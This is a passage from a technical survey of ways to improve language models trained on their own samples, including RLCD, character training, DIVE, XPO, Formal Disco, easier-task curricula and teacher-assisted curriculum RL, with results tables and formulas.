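| Before RL, bare prompt | 8.0% | 51.2% | 14.4% | 63.3% |
| Before RL, with instructions | 7.7% | 54.4% | 14.1% | 55.8% |
| Ordinary RL, bare prompt | 10.4% | 48.3% | 22.9% | 64.2% |
| Instructed training, bare prompt | 11.8% | 47.5% | 21.5% | 64.2% |
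| Instructed training, with instructions | 11.8% | 50.8% | 21.4% | 61.7% |

With the instructions, the smaller model could solve about four more of the 120 problems when given 256 samples. This gain did not carry over to the bare prompt after training, where the trained model solved fewer problems than the starting model. Training improved how often the model solved problems it could already solve.

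The larger model did no better than with ordinary RL, and before training it solved fewer problems with the instructions than without them. Dilkes and colleagues think its main obstacle was the limit on answer length, which cut off 21.6% of its answers before training. They suggest comparing pass@k with and without the instructions before training, which takes little compute and tests whether the method can help.

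The method needs no extra samples, only one more pass through the network per update and someone to write the instructions. It cannot teach the model a skill that no instruction brings out. The model still writes all the answers it learns from, but it writes many of them in response to prompts that its users will not give it.

### Using two instructions to make a preference pair

Added instructions can also create the difference between answers that preference training needs. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) wrote pairs of prompts that differ in only a word or two, such as "harmless" and "harmful". A model answered each request under both prompts, and the answer to the positive prompt automatically became the chosen one. They then fitted a preference model to these pairs of answers and used it to train LLaMA-7B with RL. LLaMA-7B had no earlier post-training.

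Suppose a model gives a harmless answer half the time. Two answers sampled from the same prompt then differ in harmlessness only half the time, and a judge has to recognise which is better. If a positive prompt makes 80% of answers harmless and a negative prompt makes 20% harmless, pairs with one answer from each prompt differ 68% of the time. Automatically labelling the positive prompt's answer as better is right for 94% of the pairs that differ.

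Human raters compared RLCD with two alternatives. In one, the model wrote two answers to the same prompt and ranked them itself. In the other, LLaMA-7B only imitated answers to the positive prompt. In each comparison, the two methods' average scores add up to nine, so 4.5 each is a tie.

| RLCD against | Model that wrote the data | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
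| Self-ranking | 7B | 5.62 to 3.38 | 5.88 to 3.12 | 5.97 to 3.03 |
| Self-ranking | 30B | 4.71 to 4.29 | 4.51 to 4.49 | 4.76 to 4.24 |
| Imitation | 7B | 4.51 to 4.49 | 5.73 to 3.27 | 5.67 to 3.33 |
| Imitation | 30B | 4.80 to 4.20 | 5.72 to 3.28 | 5.78 to 3.22 |

RLCD's large advantage over self-ranking nearly disappeared when a 30-billion-parameter model wrote and ranked the answers, probably because the larger model was a better judge. Only the 7B results use self-generated preference data, since LLaMA-7B was the model being trained in every case.

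RLCD needs no judging, but its labels are right only if the model follows the prompts. The model can also learn any other difference that the prompts cause, so Yang and colleagues advise wording the prompts as similarly as possible. *RLCSD* (2026) reports a related problem with a method that compares how well a model's answer fits with a correct solution and with an incorrect one. When the model's answer was wrong, the comparison pointed in the wrong direction 51% of the time, because the answer and the incorrect solution often contained different kinds of error. Averaging over several incorrect solutions cut this to under 8%.

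### Character training

Anthropic has used added instructions together with self-judging to give its model Claude a particular character. Willison (2024), in *8th June 2024*, quotes the company's description of the process:

1. Claude writes messages that relate to a character trait, such as questions about values.
2. Claude sees the traits and writes several answers to each message in line with them.
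3. Claude ranks its own answers by how well they fit the traits.
4. Anthropic trains a preference model on the rankings and uses it to train Claude.

The self-judges analysed earlier reward a model for confidence in its own answers. Here the judge applies written traits, which bring in outside information even though Claude writes all the messages, answers and rankings. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, a trait can be short or more detailed. For example, Anthropic's *Claude character* reports that the only trait dealing directly with AI sentience described the question as uncertain and difficult to settle.

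The main drawback is the human attention required. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just published research on how to give AI a personality* quotes the company as saying that its researchers closely check how each trait changes the model's behaviour. Such checks matter because a model that applies a trait incorrectly when writing answers may make the same mistake when ranking them.

Anthropic describes a procedure rather than a controlled experiment, so it is unclear how much the traits in the prompt contribute and how much the ranking does. *Character training induces motivation clarification* notes that outsiders don't know the exact details. It outlines an open version that generates one set of answers with a list of traits in the prompt and another without the list, which resembles RLCD more than self-ranking.

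### Keeping varied answers in the training pairs

A developer can also make better use of rare answers that the model already gives. *DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025) changes how iterative DPO selects its pairs. In each of up to six rounds, a Mistral-7B model writes 10 or 50 answers to every question, and DIVE sorts them into correct and incorrect by checking them against the known result. It adds these answers to those from all earlier rounds and removes outliers, which are often poor. It then builds a set of answers one at a time, always adding the one that increases the set's variety most. These answers form up to five pairs per question.

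The table shows the most accurate round of each run. Both measures of variety cover correct answers only.

| Benchmark and method | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Solved with 1 sample | Solved with 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, ordinary, 10 answers | 0.345 | 0.111 | 70.4% | 97.6% |
| GSM8K, ordinary, 50 answers | 0.309 | 0.106 | 71.8% | 97.5% |
| GSM8K, DIVE, 50 answers | 0.448 | 0.152 | 72.2% | 97.2% |
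| MATH, ordinary, 50 answers | 0.612 | 0.228 | 18.6% | 60.6% |
| MATH, DIVE, 50 answers | 0.692 | 0.273 | 19.4% | 58.6% |

Drawing more answers without selecting for variety made the outputs narrower, possibly because more questions then had both a correct and an incorrect answer, so each round included more training. Keeping answers from earlier rounds preserved more variety than drawing an equally large new pool each round, even though over six rounds the new pools took 210 answers per question and the accumulated pool took 60. This suggests that variety lost in early rounds is hard to recover.

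DIVE preserved different ways of solving the same problems, but it did not help the model solve more problems within 50 samples. It can only select answers that the model has already written. The data are therefore still entirely self-generated, although answers from earlier rounds are off-policy.

### Rewarding untried answers

The exploratory version of online DPO by Xie and colleagues, called XPO, draws one answer from the current policy and the other, ỹ, from the reference model. Its exploration bonus is a single term added to the DPO loss:

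$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{XPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)$$

The added term is smaller when the policy gives the reference model's answers less probability, and α sets the term's strength. In the earlier two-answer example, where both samples are usually *b*, the term lowers the probability of *b*, and the learner soon samples the rare good answer, *a*.

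The number of comparisons in XPO's guarantee depends on *coverability*, which measures how well the best sampling distribution could cover every policy the learner might choose. With two answers, coverability is at most 2, because drawing each answer half the time covers every policy, however rare *a* is under the reference model. But with a million unrelated answers, coverability is a million if the learner could choose, for each answer, a policy that always gives it. The bonus therefore does little to find one good answer among many unrelated ones. The guarantee also assumes that training minimises the loss exactly, which is difficult because the added term makes the loss non-convex even for simple models.

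Xie and colleagues ran three rounds on a Llama-3-8B model. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 reached 29.4%, versus 27.3% for iterative DPO, and the Arena-Hard score was 27.2, versus 24.9. They caution that repeating a run with a different random seed can change win rates by three to four points, so these differences may be due to chance. The benchmarks don't measure whether the model found answers it previously missed.

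XPO is easy to add to an existing online DPO run, but it still needs a judge for the new answers, all of which come from the model's current or original version.

### Training on the rarest successes

In *Formal Disco*, Poesia, Henniger and colleagues (2026) explicitly aimed for variety over several rounds. Their system writes programs along with mathematical proofs that the programs meet a specification, and an automatic verifier checks them. Each worker in the system is a language model with a particular prompt. One writes short programs, a second repairs those that fail, and a third extends those that work.

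After each round, the system measures how rare each successful program is. For a feature f, such as the arrangement of loops, a program's *surprisal* is

$$S(p) = -\log_2 P\big(f(p)\big)$$

where P(f(p)) is the share of programs with the same value of the feature. Suppose 80% of programs have no loop, 15% have one and 5% have nested loops. Their surprisals are 0.3, 2.7 and 4.3 bits. The average surprisal is the entropy, which is 0.9 bits here and would be 1.6 bits if the three kinds were equally common. The next model learns to imitate only the third of successful programs that rank as rarest on at least one of four features. As a rare kind becomes common, its surprisal falls and so does the pressure to write more of it.

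Qwen2.5-Coder-32B first learned from programs written by Claude, then generated its own. Over the following rounds, the entropy of the four chosen features generally rose in all the languages tested, and the model succeeded more often. By the last round, every feature had higher entropy than in Claude's programs, except the size of supporting proofs in one language. This is good evidence that repeatedly training a model on its own output need not narrow every aspect of that output.

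Despite the increase, human-written programs in Dafny, one of the programming languages, still varied more in the form of their logical annotations, which was not one of the chosen features. Two of the four features measure length, so the programs are longer partly as a direct result of the selection.

The system also depended on outside ideas. Each new program started from a randomly chosen README file, the document that introduces a software project. When Poesia and colleagues removed these files in a test with Claude, the entropy of the words describing the programs' subjects fell from 8.1 to 5.9 bits, equivalent to a drop from about 270 equally common words to about 60. Many of the programs were now textbook exercises, and the share of attempts that produced a verified program fell from 23.0% to 12.8%. The README files serve a similar purpose to the original data in the theory of retraining,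 although they supply topics rather than finished answers.

Another experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder on the collection to fill in missing proofs, then tested it on 357 proofs from an existing public benchmark. It solved 25.5% with one attempt at each, while the original model solved 20.7% with 32 attempts. This is a large gain in what the model can solve, but the collection began with Claude's work, so the result does not show what Qwen could have achieved from its own samples. The method also trained the model by imitation instead of with preference pairs, and it needs a reliable verifier to separate rare successes from rare mistakes.

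### Adding easier tasks

If every sample fails, selecting varied samples still provides no success to reinforce, and GRPO's advantages are all zero. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, created this situation with a graph puzzle in which several branches lead out from a central node and the model has to give the path to the end of one of them. With ten branches of ten nodes each, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never found the path.

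Four RL methods failed on this puzzle. One was an ordinary variant of GRPO, and another encouraged varied attempts so that at least one might succeed. The other two gave credit for individual steps, which might seem to solve the problem of rare successes. They measure a step's value by how much it changes the chance of eventually finding the path:

$$\hat A_{\text{step}} = V(\text{after the step}) - V(\text{before the step})$$

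VinePPO, one of these two methods, estimates V by having the model finish the answer several times from each point. If every attempt fails both before and after a step, both values are zero and the step gets no credit. In DELTA, programs could earn partial credit for passing individual tests, even when no program was complete.

The other method can use a different model to estimate V. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two models that solved about 65% and 85% of the hard puzzles. These models gave a non-zero signal for 50% to 60% of steps, but the trained model still failed and often wrote repetitive text. The researchers suspect that the estimating models were too different from the model being trained.

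Adding easier puzzles worked without any change to the algorithm:

| Puzzles added to the hard ones | Learned to solve the hard puzzles? |
|---|---|
| 5 branches of 5 nodes | yes |
| 2 branches of 5 nodes | no |
| 5 branches of 2 nodes | no |
| All three kinds | yes |

On puzzles with only two branches, the model learned to explore two and then answer, which fails when there are ten. On puzzles with very short branches, it learned to look up the answer directly without backtracking. The useful puzzles were easy enough for the model to solve sometimes but still required the same procedure as the hard ones. Mixing all the difficulties removed the need to identify those puzzles in advance.

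Practice on short problems can help a model solve longer ones. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.4, it completes five steps about 1% of the time and ten steps about 0.01% of the time. If practice on five-step problems raises the probability per step to 0.9, the model completes ten steps about 35% of the time, which gives it plenty of successes to learn from.

This is the strongest case here for learning new behaviour from a model's own samples, because the model wrote every answer and only the choice of tasks and the answer checker came from outside. The method uses training time on easier problems and needs a set of problems ordered by difficulty, which is simple to generate for a puzzle but harder to find for research mathematics or essay writing. It cannot start if the model fails even the easiest tasks. Prakash and Buvanesh tested only one small model on one kind of puzzle,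 and they leave open whether the result extends to mathematics or programming.

### Adding a few outside solutions

When no suitable easier task is available, a developer can show the model how to solve some of the hard ones. Cai and colleagues combined this with choosing which problems to train on, in a method they call boundary-aware curriculum RL, which has three rounds of three stages each.

First, the model attempts each of about 1,950 training problems up to 256 times, in three separate runs. Problems it solves only after 32 attempts count as "frontier", and those it fails within 256 count as "beyond". This search can take almost 1.5 million answers, and the model could still have a success rate of about 1% on some "beyond" problems.

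Second, the model learns to imitate a teacher model's solutions to between 20 and 43 problems from these two groups, mostly from the easier end of each. Third, it trains with GRPO on a range of difficulties chosen to include some problems it can solve.

Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five starting models and three mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points on average, with large gains for some models and large losses for others. An appendix lists scores ten points lower for three of the 15 model-benchmark combinations, which would reduce the average gain to about 7.8 points.

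The next table counts test problems by whether each model solved them within 256 attempts. The number of newly unsolved problems follows from the other counts.

| Starting model | Unsolved before | Newly solved | Newly unsolved | Teacher solutions, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 86 | 53 | 5 | 103 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 15 | 4 | 80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71 | 29 | 2 | 90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 170 | 90 | 21 | 60 |
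| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 161 | 39 | 6 | 70 |

In total, the models gained 226 problems and lost 38. The difference is too large to be chance, and it is the opposite of the pattern in *The Invisible Leash*.

Some of the gains may not reflect new mathematical ability. The DeepSeek model was built for reasoning, yet it started at 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 16.7% with 256. Scores that low could mean that many responses were cut off or lacked a final answer in the required form. The teacher's solutions all ended with a properly marked answer, so training on them might have taught the models to complete their solutions in that form as well as to reason.

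### How much is owed to the teacher

Cai and colleagues do not report a run with the same choice of problems but no teacher, or one with the teacher's solutions but no RL, so their comparison with ordinary RL combines the effects of the problem choice and the teacher's solutions. Either could matter, since the graph puzzles show that a better choice of tasks can be enough, and Yue and colleagues found that imitating a stronger model's solutions let a model solve more problems at every number of attempts.

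The training problems give a rough idea of how much of the improvement could have come from the teacher. By the end, Qwen2.5-7B could solve 21 training problems that had been "beyond" its reach at the start, and Qwen3-8B could solve 44. The teacher had supplied solutions to 40 "beyond" problems for Qwen2.5-7B and 60 for Qwen3-8B, so both models could have made all of these gains by learning the solutions they were shown. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 77 problems but was shown solutions to only 60, so it must have learned to solve at least 17 another way. The gains on the test problems also require something more general than memorising solutions, but the models may have learned the teacher's style of reasoning and applied it to new problems.

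More rounds did not always help the models solve more problems. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the number of unsolved training problems fell from 113 to 41 in the first round, then rose to 43 and 45 in the next two. Of the three models with such records, only Qwen3-8B improved in every round.

This method is only partly learning from the model's own samples. Most of the training answers are the model's own, but a few dozen written solutions from outside can contain far more new information than the same number of rankings. The method resembles mixing a model's own preference pairs with pairs from other models, except that it uses outside answers only where the model's own attempts nearly always fail. It needs a teacher that can solve those problems, and the developer of the strongest available model may have to use human teachers.
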